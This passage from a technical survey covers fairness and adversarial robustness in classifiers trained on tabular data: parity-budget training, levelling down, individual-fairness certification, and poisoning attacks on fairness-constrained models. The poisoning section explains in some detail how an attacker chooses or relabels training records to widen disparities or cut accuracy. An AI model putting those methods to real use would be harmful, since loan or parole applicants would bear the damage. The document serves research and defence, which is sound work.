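Rivas and Frank prove that the gap reverses exactly when the relative shift exceeds the original gap. This is true by arithmetic for any model, so the experiment can't confirm or refute it. The experiment does measure the size of the shift, which varied between runs. Under attack at this budget, the logistic regression's equal-opportunity gaps in the three runs were −6.5, +3.1 and −4.8 points. An average close to zero therefore does not mean that any one model satisfies equal opportunity. Across both models and all four attack strengths (including no attack),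 the gap changed sign between the loosest and strictest budgets in 18 of 24 cases.

### Levelling down

A parity gap can close because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it *levelling down* when a method makes better-off groups worse off just to reduce a disparity. They are mainly concerned with losses that don't help the disadvantaged group. Such losses can happen because a parity measure records only the difference between groups. Training then closes the gap in whichever way loses the least accuracy, even if the measured quantity is valuable in itself, such as the share of cancers that a screening programme finds.

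The logistic regression closed its gap mainly by giving men fewer positive predictions. For 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the reported rates on real inputs work out roughly as follows:

| People with a positive prediction | Adversarial training | With a budget of 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, high earners | 180 | 131 |
| Men, low earners | 68 | 34 |
| Women, high earners | 46 | 51 |
| Women, low earners | 18 | 22 |

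If a positive prediction means a loan, 49 men who deserved one lose it and five women who deserved one gain it. About 90% of the reduction in the gap comes from the drop in men's rate, compared with 78% in the network.

Rivas and Frank describe this as a levelling-down component. Mittelstadt and colleagues object most to levelling down when the losses are unnecessary, and it is less clear that men's losses were unnecessary here. A model that can't see a person's sex has to use the same rule for everyone, so it may be unable to raise women's rates without changing men's. Settling this would require looking for a model that gives women the same rates with a smaller loss for men.

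Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require every group's rate to reach an acceptable level. The bank from the earlier examples approves 80% of reliable borrowers in group 0 and 70% in group 1. It could satisfy an equal-opportunity constraint by approving 70% in both groups. A minimum of 80% would require the bank to approve four more reliable borrowers in group 1 and would give it no reason to refuse any in group 0, although the bank might also approve more people who default.

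The same training loop could enforce a minimum average probability for each group's reliable borrowers. The developer would replace *g* with the amount by which a group's average falls short of that minimum. Measuring the shortfall on perturbed inputs would also enforce the minimum under attack, with the same caveat that probabilities differ from decisions. Rivas and Frank tested only a limit on the gap.

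### How far the results reach

The training attack could move a feature by only 0.10, a third of what the test attack allowed, so training at the full radius might give more protection and reduce accuracy further. The additional accuracy lost to the parity budget could grow or shrink.

The test attack used only one random starting point. This hardly matters for the logistic regression, because the best direction for each feature never changes and the ten steps are long enough to reach the limit from any starting point. The network's loss is less regular, so several starting points or AutoAttack would give a more reliable figure. Both models also need testing against a parity attack, because the gaps of 9 to 10 points come from an attack designed to cause errors.

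The perturbations are not always realistic either. Adult records education twice, as a number and as a category, and the attack can change the number without changing the category. A lender that checked applications for consistency would catch some of these inputs.

The main weakness of the design is that it doesn't include a fairness-constrained model without adversarial training. If such a model also lost about five points of balanced accuracy, the parity constraint would explain the loss, and adversarial training would add little to it. If it lost only one point, the two methods would be in conflict. Rivas and Frank leave this comparison to future work, along with one between the budget and a fixed fairness weight. Without that second comparison, there is no evidence that the budget gives more accuracy for the same parity gap, so its advantage is that a developer can state the target in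 advance.

They tested a form of adversarial training that takes less computation, which adds ten perturbed copies of the data to the training set once, using attacks on an ordinary model. At a radius of 0.3, the network's balanced accuracy was 4.5%, compared with 74.2% when training generated new attacks for each batch. The network had learned to resist attacks on a different model, so it was still vulnerable to new attacks computed against it.

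### Other joint objectives

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair and Robust Classification*, add both aims to the ordinary loss with fixed weights:

$$\min_\theta\ L(\theta)+\lambda_F\,|q(\theta)|+\lambda_R\,L_{adv}(\theta).$$

They tested this on Adult, COMPAS and hospital records, with race and sex as protected attributes. They also tried applying the two methods in sequence. When they added perturbed examples to the data and then applied a fairness method, the parity gap returned to nearly the level of a model with no fairness method. On COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, it could exceed that level. Applying the fairness method before adversarial training also widened the gap. Their explanation is that the perturbed examples are biased, with labels that correlate strongly with the protected attribute.

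Sun and colleagues conclude that training has to handle fairness and robustness together. Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion, because both fairness methods they applied before adversarial training only edit or reweight the data, so nothing limits the fairness gap once adversarial training begins. Chai and Wang had more success when they edited labels before adversarial training or adjusted thresholds after it.

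The joint objective lowered accuracy on Adult by at most 4.24%, in settings with parity gaps as small as 0.9 points and robust accuracy as high as 83%. This is ordinary accuracy, which can change little even when accuracy for high earners falls sharply. In the logistic regression of Rivas and Frank, the budget lowered balanced accuracy on real inputs by 4.9 points, but the counts above imply that ordinary accuracy fell by only about 1.5 points for men and rose slightly for women. Among men, 49 high earners lost a correct positive prediction, but 34 low earners lost an incorrect one, which partly offsets the loss.

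Sun and colleagues also measured the angle between the gradients of the fairness and robustness terms. An angle above 90° means that improving one tends to worsen the other. The terms competed during the first 20 passes, after which most angles settled close to 90°. They take this as a sign that the two aims are compatible, but the evidence is weak because their network has thousands of parameters, and unrelated directions in so many dimensions are usually almost at right angles.

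They propose a method for developers who control the data but not the model. It repeatedly flips the training labels that most affect the parity gap and adds perturbed examples, until a stand-in model meets limits on fairness and robustness. On Adult, it flipped 6.3% of labels and added perturbed examples equal to 15.6% of the data. Accuracy fell by up to 7.5% on Adult and 10.3% on COMPAS. The edited data worked when the final model had the same architecture as the stand-in, but usually failed when the stand-in was a logistic regression and the final model was a neural network.

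*FaiR-N*, which builds distance to the decision boundary into training, also has a joint objective with fixed weights. Let $D_a$ be the average distance in group *a*, counting approved applicants as zero, and let *D* be the average distance for everyone, approved or not. Sharma and colleagues minimise

$$L(\theta)+\lambda_F\,|D_0-D_1|+\frac{\lambda_R}{D}.$$

The fairness term compares the groups' *recourse*, the change a refused applicant needs to be approved. If a woman needs $10,000 more income to get a loan and a similar man needs $5,000, the model treats them unequally even though it refuses both. If every refused applicant counted as one unit regardless of distance, $D_a$ would be the refusal rate and the term would measure demographic parity. Giving the fairness term too much weight pushes the model to approve everyone, because approved applicants add nothing to the gap.

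Sharma and colleagues also measured recourse directly, without relying on the network's raw outputs. For each refused person in Adult, they searched for the smallest change to the input that would lead to approval. The difference in this measure between men and women fell from 0.68 to 0.06. This is good evidence that the method improves fairness, but without a PGD test, its protection cannot be compared with that of the other methods.

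*On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2023) changes the attack used in adversarial training on images. Its PGD step perturbs training photographs to make the model as unfair as possible, and the model then trains on them with a loss that gives each demographic group equal total weight. Unlike the budget method, this prepares the model for attacks on parity, but it sets no limit on the final parity gap.

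They tested the method on models trained with poisoned data, but not against evasion attacks. In one test, a network predicted from celebrity photographs whether a person was young, with sex as the protected attribute. Poisoning had raised its demographic parity gap from 5.1 to 32.8 points. The defence reduced the gap only to 16.1 points, and raised balanced accuracy from 73.4% to 78.8%.

Some methods with similar names pursue different goals. Mousavi and colleagues (2023) retrain a network with an adversarial loss on the parts of the data that are easy to attack and an ordinary loss on the rest. This aims to even out robustness across those parts, so it doesn't directly control the rate of positive predictions. *FAST-CAD* (2025), a system for diagnosing strokes, uses "adversarial" training to hide age, gender and posture from the classifier, as in adversarial debiasing. For "worst-group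 robustness", it gives more weight to whichever of 12 demographic groups has the highest loss, and neither technique involves perturbed inputs.

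## Individual fairness trained as robustness to perturbation

Joint training for parity and robustness needs a separate term for each, because parity compares averages over groups while an attack changes one person's input. *Individual fairness* instead requires a model to treat similar people similarly. This requirement has almost the same form as robustness, so developers can train for it with the same tools.

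### Similar people and perturbed inputs

Dwork and colleagues proposed the standard definition in 2011. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, write it as a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output *h* can change:

$$d_y\big(h(x),h(x')\big)\le \kappa\, d_x(x,x')\quad\text{for all } x,x'.$$

The similarity metric $d_x$ measures how far apart two people are for the purposes of the decision, and $d_y$ measures how far apart their outcomes are. If κ is 0.5 and the outcome is a probability of approval, the probabilities for two applicants at a distance of 0.2 can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The metric can also assign a distance of zero to two different people, for instance if they differ only in race, and the model must then give them the same outcome.

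Robustness within a radius ε requires $f(x')=f(x)$ whenever $\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$. For yes-or-no decisions, many papers define individual fairness in the same way but replace the ball around *x* with the set of people comparable to *x*. This set can be very long in one direction and have no width in another, whereas the ball is equally wide for every feature.

Suppose a bank uses an applicant's income and an index of their neighbourhood, both standardised. The index mostly reflects group membership, with typical values of +1 in group 0 and −1 in group 1, so a regulator decides that applicants with the same income are comparable wherever they live. An attacker can move each feature by 0.3.

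| Model approves if | Applicant (income, neighbourhood) | Score | Lowest score under attack | Score with neighbourhood at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income + neighbourhood > 0 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| income > 0 | (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Robustness and individual fairness do not imply each other. The first model's decision for its applicant is robust, but the model would refuse someone with the same income from a typical group 1 neighbourhood. The second model treats everyone with the same income alike, but a small change to the declared income reverses its decision.

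The second model still fails the Lipschitz condition, because applicants just above and just below the threshold get opposite decisions. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that a random threshold can fix this. If the bank draws each applicant's threshold uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, luck decides some applications, but the chance of approval rises steadily with income, and two people whose incomes differ by 0.1 have chances at most 10 percentage points apart.

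### Training on the worst comparable person

Yurochkin and colleagues' method, *sensitive subspace robustness* (SenSR), first finds the directions in the data that encode the protected attribute. On the Adult income data, they trained a logistic regression to predict sex from the other features and took its weights as one sensitive direction. They used the sex and race features as two more. To measure the distance between two people, SenSR removes any part of their difference that lies along these directions and takes the length of what remains. In the bank example, two applicants who differ by 0.3 in income and 2 in neighbourhood are only 0.3 apart.

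Training then repeats three steps:

1. For each person $x_i$ with label $y_i$, search by gradient for the input *x* that maximises $L(\theta,x,y_i)-\lambda\,d_x^2(x,x_i)$. This is the comparable person on whom the model does worst.
2. Raise λ if the average squared distance moved is over a fixed budget, and lower it otherwise.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the inputs it found, keeping the original labels.

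This is adversarial training with a different distance. The budget limits the average perturbation, so the search can use most of it on a few people, whereas PGD limits each person's perturbation to the same radius.

Adversarial training and SenSR would change the bank's first model differently. With weights $w_1$ on income and $w_2$ on neighbourhood, an ordinary attack can lower a score by ε(|$w_1$| + |$w_2$|), so adversarial training discourages reliance on either feature. SenSR's search can change the neighbourhood index without penalty. If $w_2$ is not zero, the search can use this to raise the loss sharply, so training pushes $w_2$ towards zero and puts much less pressure on $w_1$.

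Yurochkin and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies words as positive or negative. Names should all get the same score, but an ordinary network scored names typical of white Americans 7.01 higher on average than names typical of African Americans. SenSR reduced the gap to 0.30, and accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%. It found the sensitive directions using a list of popular baby names, with no information about race. A robust training method based on ordinary Euclidean distance had the same accuracy as SenSR but left a gap of 3.88, so more than half of SenSR's reduction came from its choice of distance.

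The experiment on Adult used copies of each person that differed only in sex and race, or only in being a husband or a wife, and measured how often all the copies got the same prediction. The last two columns combine the accuracy gaps for high earners and for low earners, in percentage points.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Same prediction, husband or wife | Same prediction, any sex and race | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
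|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 17.9 | 8.9 |
| Sensitive directions deleted | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 14.5 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 6.8 | 5.5 |

SenSR had the smallest group gaps and the best consistency between husbands and wives, even though its sensitive directions did not explicitly include that difference. It also lost four points of balanced accuracy, the most of any method in the table. Adversarial debiasing more than halved the gap between the sexes but made the model less consistent between similar individuals than ordinary training did.

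These experiments measured only fairness, so they do not show that a SenSR model resists an ordinary PGD attack on income or working hours. The second bank model is a reason to doubt that it does.

### Certificates for individual people

A gradient search can miss the worst comparable person, just as PGD can miss the worst perturbation. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for proving that a given person is not treated unfairly. The method first transforms the data so that individual fairness becomes ordinary robustness.

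A regulator writes down a similarity rule, for example that two people are similar if all their categorical features except race match and no numerical feature differs by more than α. A data producer trains an encoder, a network that converts each person's record into a list of 20 numbers, so that similar people end up close together. For each person, the producer then solves an optimisation problem exactly to find the greatest distance between that person's encoding and the encoding of anyone similar. A data consumer, such as a bank, doesn't need to know the rule. It adversarially trains a classifier on the encodings and tries to prove that its decision for each person stays the same within that distance. If the proof succeeds, everyone similar to that person gets the same decision.

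The table shows the share of people in the test set who have a certificate under a rule that combines changes to categorical features with small changes to numerical ones. The baseline uses the same architecture but omits the fairness term.

| Dataset | Certified, baseline | Certified, fair encoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% → 81.3% |
| COMPAS | 30.9% | 75.6% | 65.6% → 63.7% |
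| German Credit | 68.0% | 95.5% | 76.0% → 70.0% |
| Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 80.7% → 80.7% |
| Law School | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% → 84.5% |

Ruoss and colleagues attribute the low certified share for Law School to the small weight they gave the fairness term there. People without a certificate may still be treated fairly, because the proof must hold for every point in a box around the encodings of similar people, including points that correspond to nobody.

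This rule combines fairness and robustness in one condition. A certified person's decision can't change if someone alters their race, their numerical features by up to α, or both. On Adult, 97.6% of decisions are stable in this sense and 81.3% are correct, so at least 78.9% must be both. This proven lower bound on robust accuracy for these changes is only 4.4 points below the baseline's accuracy with no attack. Here, fairness and robustness can be combined with a modest loss of accuracy, although the result covers only small networks and the α the regulator chose.

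It is hard to write a rule for which people in photographs count as similar, so Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, define similarity using the internal representation of a generative image model. They train an encoder adversarially to give similar people nearby representations and use smoothing to certify the result. Certified individual fairness rose by up to 90% with little effect on accuracy.

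### Certificates for every possible input

A useful classifier cannot be robust around every possible input. If it were, a chain of overlapping perturbation balls could link any two applicants, and everyone would get the same decision. Individual fairness can hold for every input if "similar" means identical except for the protected attribute, because people with different incomes can still get different decisions.

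Tools that verify robustness therefore don't transfer directly to individual fairness. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) explains that a robustness verifier applied to the whole input space would try to prove that all applicants get the same decision. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) makes the same point and verifies fairness by comparing two copies of a network whose inputs differ only in the protected attribute.

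FairQuant computes the range of possible outputs for all women in some region of the input space, and separately for all men. If both ranges lie on the same side of the threshold, the region is fair. If not, FairQuant splits the region and repeats the check. In one example, a hiring network uses sex, an interview score from 1 to 5 and years of experience from 0 to 5, which gives 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. The first check is inconclusive, so FairQuant splits the region by interview score, which certifies the 12 pairs with scores of 4 or 5. Another split certifies the six pairs with a score of 3.

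Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks and found at least one unfair pair in each. The certified share of the input space was between 19% and 91% for the 12 Adult networks, and at least 97% for all seven COMPAS networks. Most inputs in that space match no real person. German Credit, for example, has over 435 trillion possible inputs and 1,000 records, so a network with a high certified share could still treat many actual applicants unfairly.

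A search that finds no unfair pair is weaker evidence of fairness than a certificate. The search tool PyFair, from *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), can verify fairness only if it represents the network exactly and completes an exhaustive search.

This narrow definition is easy to satisfy by leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs, because changing the attribute then can't change the decision. This is why deleting the sensitive directions gave 100% consistency across sex and race on Adult. But the model can still use a substitute for the attribute, such as neighbourhood or being a husband. Certificates under this definition are most useful for models that need the attribute, such as a medical model that uses age.

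Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to guarantee the narrow form of fairness during training. They start with a network that a verifier has proved fair, an easy proof because the network gives nearly everyone the same output. They then randomly change some people's protected attributes as the network trains, so that it doesn't learn to depend on them. In nine tests on six datasets, changing the attribute never altered a test-set decision, and accuracy was 0.7 points lower on average than with ordinary training.

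Their theoretical guarantee is limited because the proof treats each training step as small enough to be linear and shows only that the expected update preserves fairness, so an actual run could drift away from fairness. They applied the verifier only to the untrained networks. Their comparison with Ruoss and colleagues' method also needs care. For Law School, they report that 25.6% of people are treated fairly after ordinary training and 51.1% with that method. Ruoss and colleagues had certified these same shares under a rule based on categories, but a certified share is a lower bound, so the true shares under that rule could be higher.

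### Repairing a trained network

In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) change an unfair network until it is provably fair for 100 chosen people. Their method, ProF, first adjusts the earlier layers so that similar people produce similar internal values. It then finds the smallest change to the final layer that gives each chosen person the same decision as everyone similar to them.

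It is hard to know which internal values are possible. In one example, a network computes 1 − 0.1($h_1$ + $h_2$), where $h_1$ and $h_2$ can each be as high as 14 but their sum never exceeds 16. Shrinking the weights from 0.1 to 1/16 would therefore be enough to keep the output from going negative. A repair that ignored the limit on the sum would have to allow for both values being 14 at once, which would give an output of −1.8, so it would shrink the weights to 1/28. ProF tracks how both values depend on the input, which gives it an upper bound of 19.6 on the sum. It can then change the network less and preserve more of its accuracy.

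In nine tests on four datasets, the average share of the 100 people with an unfair counterpart fell from 9.2% to zero, as the proof guarantees. Across the full datasets, where the proof gives no guarantee, the share fell from 10.6% to 0.4%, and accuracy dropped by 2.3 points. Tools that search for unfair pairs found more problems than random sampling did. On Adult with race as the protected attribute, one such tool still found 74% as many unfair pairs as before the repair.

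ProF also works with broader similarity rules. When similar people could also differ slightly in one other feature, such as by one working hour a week in the Adult dataset, the unfair share across the full datasets fell from 6.7% to 0.5% on average.

### Group parity and the choice of metric

A model can be individually fair and still have a large parity gap. Rivas and Frank's income models did not use sex as an input, so they satisfied the narrow definition exactly. Without a parity constraint, however, they gave men a positive prediction about 18 points more often than women.

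The Lipschitz condition limits the parity gap if the groups are similar under the metric. If the groups are the same size and each member of one is paired with a member of the other, the difference in average outcome is at most κ times the average distance within the pairs. With the bank's random threshold, κ is 1, so if paired incomes differ by 0.3 on average, the approval rates can differ by up to 30 percentage points. A developer who needs a smaller gap has to add a parity constraint, which may force the model to treat people with similar incomes differently.

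Guarantees of group parity require different methods. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) train an encoder, then train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the encodings. They use the second model's performance on held-out data to bound the demographic parity gap of any classifier built on those encodings. The bound holds with a chosen probability if the second model is close to the best possible, but it does not guarantee fair treatment of any particular person.

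Individual fairness also depends entirely on the similarity metric. If the regulator had decided that neighbourhood was a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, the two applicants with the same income would not have counted as similar, and the bank's first model could have passed. Ruoss and colleagues warn that even a careful regulator may build bias into the metric, and that a model which treats everyone equally badly is individually fair.

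Yurochkin and colleagues prove that unfairness measured on a sample approaches its true value as the sample grows, but error in a learned metric adds a term that more data does not remove unless the metric also improves. They also found that a metric can be too specific. When they built it from the same 94 names they used for testing, the racial gap fell further, from 0.30 to 0.11. But the gap between "Let's go get Italian food" and the same sentence about Mexican food was 1.11, compared with 0.23 for the metric learned from the broader list of baby names.

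## Poisoning attacks on fairness-constrained training

A group fairness constraint can only equalise rates among the people in the training set, so an attacker who adds records to that set can change what the constraint requires. A few records are enough if one of the groups is small.

### Why small groups give an attacker leverage

Suppose a bank trains a model on 5,000 reliable borrowers from group 0, 50 from group 1, and many people who defaulted. The model wrongly refuses 10% of the reliable borrowers in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. An attacker then adds 50 records of people who look like defaulters but are labelled "repaid", and the model refuses all 50.

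| Attacker adds 50 records to | Refused, group 0 | Refused, group 1 | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 500 of 5,000 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0 points |
| Group 0 | 550 of 5,050 (10.9%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.9 points |
| Group 1 | 500 of 5,000 (10%) | 55 of 100 (55%) | 45 points |

Unconstrained training gives every record the same weight in the average loss, so it makes little difference which group the attacker chooses. The fairness constraint instead averages within each *cell*, the people who share a group and an outcome, so a record's weight is one divided by the size of its cell. After the attack, that weight is 1/100 in group 1 and 1/5,050 in group 0. Adding *k* misclassified records to a cell of *m* people with error rate *e* raises the cell's measured error rate by *k*(1 − *e*)/(*m* + *k*).

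Training now has to close a 45-point gap caused entirely by the attacker's records. The model can learn to approve those records, but then it will also approve real defaulters who look like them. It can also refuse more of the reliable borrowers in group 0. If it did only that, it would have to refuse 55% of them, so 50 poisoned records would lead to 2,250 fewer correct approvals. The constraint would hold on the training data, but among real applicants the bank would refuse 55% of reliable borrowers in group 0 and 10% in group 1.

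### An attack on equalised odds

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, designed an attack that exploits this leverage. Let $D_c$ be the clean training data, with *n* records, and let $D_p$ be the poison, with ρ*n* records, so that ρ is the poison ratio. The fairness gap Δ is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. The attacker wants to solve

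$$\max_{D_p}\ \mathbb E\big[L(\hat\theta,x,y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p)\ \text{ subject to }\ \Delta(\theta;D_c\cup D_p)\le\gamma .$$

This is a *bilevel* problem, with one optimisation inside another. The developer trains the best model that keeps the gap within γ, and the attacker picks the poison that makes this model perform worst on new people. An exact solution is out of reach, because every candidate set of poison needs its own constrained training run. Chang and colleagues simplify the problem in three ways:

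1. They replace the loss on new people with the loss on the training data, including the poison.
2. They replace the constraint with a penalty of weight λ, so the attacker maximises the lowest value that training can reach for loss plus λΔ.
3. They estimate each poisoned record's effect on the gap separately, by asking what the gap would be if all ρ*n* poisoned records were copies of that one.

The attack can then choose records one at a time. At each step it takes the candidate with the highest score,

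$$\rho\,L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\Delta\big(\theta;\,D_c\cup\{\rho n\text{ copies of }(x,y)\}\big),$$

and updates a stand-in model by one gradient step before choosing the next. Take ρ = 0.1 and λ = 10. A candidate from a large cell has a loss of 4, and copying it would produce a gap of 0.05, so it scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. A candidate from a small cell has a loss of only 2, but copying it would produce a gap of 0.5, so it scores 0.2 + 5 = 5.2 and the attack selects it. With λ = 0, the method becomes an earlier attack on unconstrained models and would select the first candidate.

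One version of the attack includes the fairness gap in the stand-in model's updates, while the other uses only the ordinary loss. Chang and colleagues proved that the first version is close to optimal if the loss and the gap are both convex, but the real equalised-odds gap isn't convex. The second version has no such guarantee, but it did more damage in most of their tests on COMPAS.

They consider two attackers, neither of whom can add made-up people to the data. A *sampling* attacker chooses which genuine records enter the training data, like an employee who decides which old loan files to digitise. A *labelling* attacker can also flip the recorded outcomes. Both know the clean data, the type of model, its training settings and the fairness constraint.

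### Results on COMPAS

Chang and colleagues attacked logistic regressions that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, with race as the protected attribute. They enforced equalised odds in two ways. One turns the constraint into a series of weighted training problems and allows a small gap. The other, the method of Hardt and colleagues, adjusts a trained model's decisions until the gap on the training data is zero. The table gives averages over 100 runs at a poison ratio of 10%. The attack on the unconstrained model targets accuracy alone, while the attacks on the others use the second version with a large λ.

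| Training | Test accuracy: clean | Sampling | Labelling | Test gap: clean | Sampling | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 93.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% | 21 | 26 | 28 |
| Gap limited to 10 points | 94.0% | 80.6% | 77.6% | 11 | 29 | 28 |
| Gap limited to 1 point | 93.5% | 73.1% | 71.0% | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| Exact equalised odds | 87.4% | 71.6% | 70.1% | 7 | 53 | 55 |

The sampling attack raised the test gap from 6 to 37 points in the model trained to a limit of 1 point, and from 7 to 53 points in the model with exact equalised odds. Both gaps were then larger than the 21-point gap of a clean model with no fairness method. The attack reduced accuracy by 6 points without a constraint, 13 with the loose limit, 20 with the strict limit and 16 with exact equalised odds. The loss therefore doesn't grow steadily with strictness, although the model with exact equalised odds started from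 a lower accuracy.

Most of the poisoned records were in the smallest cell, minority-group members with a positive label. This cell held 7.2% of the clean training data, or about 152 people, and the attacker had 211 records to add. The unconstrained model classified almost none of the poisoned records correctly, which means it largely did not fit them. The model with the 1-point limit got about 20% of them right, and almost 40% when the attacker added twice as many records, while its accuracy on the clean training data fell. The majority group lost more accuracy than the minority group in the fair models, whereas the minority group lost more in the unconstrained model.

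The leverage argument roughly predicts the damage to the exactly fair model. If all 211 records joined the smallest cell, and the model misclassified all of them but none of the cell's 152 real people, the cell's measured error rate would be 211/363, or 58%. To match that rate, the model would have to misclassify 58% of the majority group's positive cases, leaving a test gap of 58 points. Those cases make up 32% of the data, so accuracy would fall by about 18 points. The measured gap was 53 points, and accuracy fell by 16 points.

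However, the way the data was prepared helped the attacker. Chang and colleagues first trained a model on all 5,278 records, then removed the 40% with the highest loss from the clean training and test data. This raised a logistic regression's accuracy from about 67% to 94%, which makes damage easier to see. The removed records, or hard examples, went to the attacker and made up 80% of its pool. The pool contained about 630 positive cases from the minority group, four times as many as the clean training data, and nearly all of these cases were hard examples. The sampling attacker adds only genuine records, but next to the cleaned data they look much like mislabelled ones. A developer who trained on all the records would start with a far less accurate model, and the experiment doesn't measure how much worse an attack could make it.

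The sampling attack had less effect on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, partly because the attacker ran out of high-earning women at a poison ratio of about 7.7% and had to add other people. The exactly fair model's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 90.1%, and its gap rose from 3 to 19 points. The labelling attack cut the same model's accuracy to 81.1%, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone. Even flipping labels at random raised the gap to 24 points in the two strictest models, compared with 8 in the unconstrained one.

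### The choice of criterion matters

Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, repeated the sampling attack on COMPAS with a different linear model, a support vector machine, removing hard examples in the same way. The exactly fair model's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 74.0%, much as before, but its fairness gap rose only from 9.5 to 15.6 points. They describe the version of the algorithm whose updates include the fairness gap. In the original tests, that version raised the exactly fair model's gap to 25 points, not 53, which explains part of the difference. The loss of accuracy is therefore better established than the very large gaps.

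Van and colleagues also built an attack of their own, which maximises a weighted mix of the model's loss and its fairness gap. It measures how much a candidate would add to the gap given the poison already chosen, instead of imagining many copies of it. The attack works against equalised odds and demographic parity. These are the test gaps, in percentage points, when a sampling attacker aims only at the gap:

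| Limit on the training gap | Equalised odds, clean | Equalised odds, attacked | Demographic parity, clean | Demographic parity, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.8 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 16.9 | 16.8 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 16.4 | 10.7 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 18.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 9.5 | 19.0 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Under attack, a stricter fairness limit led to a larger gap in models trained for equalised odds but a smaller one in models trained for demographic parity, where the attack made almost no difference. When the attacker targeted accuracy instead, the equalised-odds models lost 14 to 15 points of accuracy and the demographic-parity models lost 5 to 7.

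The likely explanation is that poisoned records have less leverage over demographic parity, which compares whole groups. The minority group had about 840 people in the training data, while its smallest cell had 152. Adding 211 records can therefore move the group's measured rate of positive predictions by at most 20 points, compared with 58 for the cell's error rate. The demographic parity gap is also calculated without labels, so an attacker can influence it only through the poisoned records' features and the model's ordinary loss. A stronger attacker who could alter one feature of each record did widen the gap by 5 to 8 points, except in the exactly fair model.

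### Attacks that aim for disparity

Attackers can use poisoning, like evasion, to make a model unfair instead of inaccurate. Most such attacks target models with no fairness constraint, so they show how easily poisoned data can create a disparity but not whether a constraint makes this harder or easier.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, adjust the features of each poisoned record by following a gradient. To define the goal, they relabel a validation set so that everyone in the disadvantaged group is positive and everyone in the advantaged group is negative. The attack then maximises the model's loss on this set, which pushes the model to refuse the disadvantaged group and approve the other. For a linear model, the gradient with respect to a poisoned record $x_c$ is

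$$-\big(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta L_{train}\big)\big(\nabla^2_\theta L_{train}\big)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_{val}.$$

The factors, from right to left, describe which parameter changes would widen the disparity, how easily the parameters move given the training data, and how moving the poisoned record would change the parameters. The attack starts from a real record with its label flipped, because the gradient may be zero for a record that the model already classifies correctly.

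On COMPAS, the attack widened the gaps between groups more than it affected accuracy. It also worked when the attacker had no access to the target model and optimised the poison against a stand-in trained on similar data. The poison transferred well from logistic regression to support vector machines and naive Bayes, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests. Above a poison ratio of about 20%, the attack without model access became erratic and sometimes cut accuracy sharply, so the model's owner would be more likely to notice it.

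*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) proposed two further attacks. The *influence attack* also follows gradients, but maximises the model's loss plus the covariance between group membership and a person's position relative to the decision boundary. In the paper's tests, it widened the gaps more than the objective of Solans and colleagues did. As written, the algorithm evaluates its objective on the test data, which a real attacker would have to approximate. The *anchoring attack* needs no gradients. The attacker picks a refused person in the advantaged group and adds nearly identical people from that group with the label "approved", then does the reverse in the disadvantaged group. The added people shift the decision boundary around both of those picked.

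Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, analyse the extreme case of a model that approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. They prove that an attacker who can add unlimited poisoned data can force this outcome on a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature as independent evidence about the outcome it predicts. The attacker adds records of advantaged people labelled positive and disadvantaged people labelled negative, randomises their other features, and keeps the two labels equally common. As this data accumulates, the other features become uninformative and group membership determines the prediction.

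The word "unlimited" matters because a limited number of poisoned records may not make group membership outweigh an applicant's other features. If the bank's 200 past borrowers were its training data, and 40 people in group 1 had repaid while 60 had defaulted, being in group 1 would count as evidence of default by a factor of 60/40, or 1.5. Adding 10 reliable borrowers to group 0 and 10 defaulters to group 1, a poison ratio of 10%, would raise the factor only to 70/40, or 1.75. Adding 100 of each, as many poisoned records as clean ones, would raise it to 4. An applicant from group 1 whose other features favour repayment by more than 4 to 1 would still get the loan.

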